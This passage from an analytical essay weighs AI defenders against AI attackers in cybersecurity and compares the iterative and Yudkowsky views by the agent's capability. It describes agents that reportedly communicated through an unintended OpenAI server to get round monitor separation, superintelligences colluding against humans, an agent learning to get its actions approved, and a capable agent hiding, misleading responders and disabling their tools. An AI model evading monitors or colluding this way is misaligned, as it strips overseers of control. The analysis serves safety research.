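AI defenders, which did not exist for most of the internet's history, could become a new reason the harm stays tolerable. They are already useful for fixing flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The same official warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale.

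More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter in August. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they said organisations had only months to prepare and mentioned hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The signatories also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of them sell such tools, but the NCSC shares their concern and does not sell any.

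AI defenders need permission to act fast if they are to stop a capable agent. But a mistake by a defender's agent may shut down the hospital it is supposed to protect, whereas an attacker's agent that makes a mistake breaks somebody else's computers. Owners therefore have good reason to have a person make the final decision, which can delay the response by hours at a weekend. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. Defensive tools also have to reach organisations with small budgets and old equipment, and their safeguards must not block legitimate investigators, as happened to Hugging Face.

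A harder requirement is that the defending system must not share the attacker's faults or take its side. If a company's monitor is a copy of the model it monitors, one flaw in training may affect both. Yudkowsky doubts that rival superintelligences would keep each other in check, because he expects them to negotiate a deal that leaves humans out. His argument assumes that nobody knows how to align any of them and that they can bargain freely, so it is much weaker when applied to a simpler monitor that can't communicate with the agent it watches. But the July agents found a way to communicate through a server that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, so developers can't assume that a monitor and an agent will stay separated.

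A commenter on his essay is more hopeful about large systems of AI agents that check each other's work. Companies and governments achieve things that no single employee could, and their internal rules make them easier to steer than a dictator. But the commenter also warns that the checks could catch every small failure for years, until an agent learned how to get its actions approved, and by then people would trust whatever the system approved.

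### Weaker, equal and far more capable agents

Much of the dispute becomes clearer once we specify how capable the agent is compared with the people and AI systems defending against it.

| The agent's ability | What defenders of the iterative view expect | What Yudkowsky's side expects |
|---|---|---|
| Below that of its defenders | Defenders catch it and correct the fault | Mostly the same, but the correction may fail in a stronger system |
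| About equal | A rough period with serious losses, then recovery, as after the worms | Recovery is possible, but some failures may already be final |
| Far beyond | Preparation with earlier AI systems prevents the failure or keeps it survivable | The first serious failure is the last |

The old methods work against a weaker agent because it makes mistakes that defenders can recognise, and they can rebuild what it damages. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly fit this description, since ordinary incident response removed them once somebody investigated.

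Even when attacker and defenders are equally capable, they have different advantages. The attacker chooses the moment and needs only one gap, while the defenders know their own systems, can disconnect them and can call for help. The outcome also depends on how much damage one failure can do. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attacks in time and face 100 independent attacks, the chance that they stop all of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Missing one attack in a hundred would be an excellent result for a police force, or for the internet as it has been, but a disaster if any one of those attacks could cause an irrecoverable loss.

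An agent far more capable than its defenders could threaten every part of the recovery condition. It could avoid detection until it was ready, mislead the people who respond and disable the tools they would use. A list of today's protections is a poor guide to whether it would succeed, because those protections cover only the routes of attack that people have thought of. The agent would still have to act in a physical world where many things take time. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that such an agent makes sense as a forecast. Christiano and Carlsmith can allow that it might exist one day, but they rely on the work that people and earlier AI systems will have done by then.

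The predictions therefore differ least where there is most evidence. Everyone expects defenders to catch weak agents, so another such incident should change few minds. Repairs are more informative, because the iterative view gains support if methods that correct one generation of models keep working on the next without much extra effort, while Yudkowsky's side gains support if each new generation needs new repairs for old faults. The recovery condition suggests also measuring whether defenders' time to detect and respond is falling faster than the time attackers need, on staffed networks where attackers and defenders both use the best available AI.
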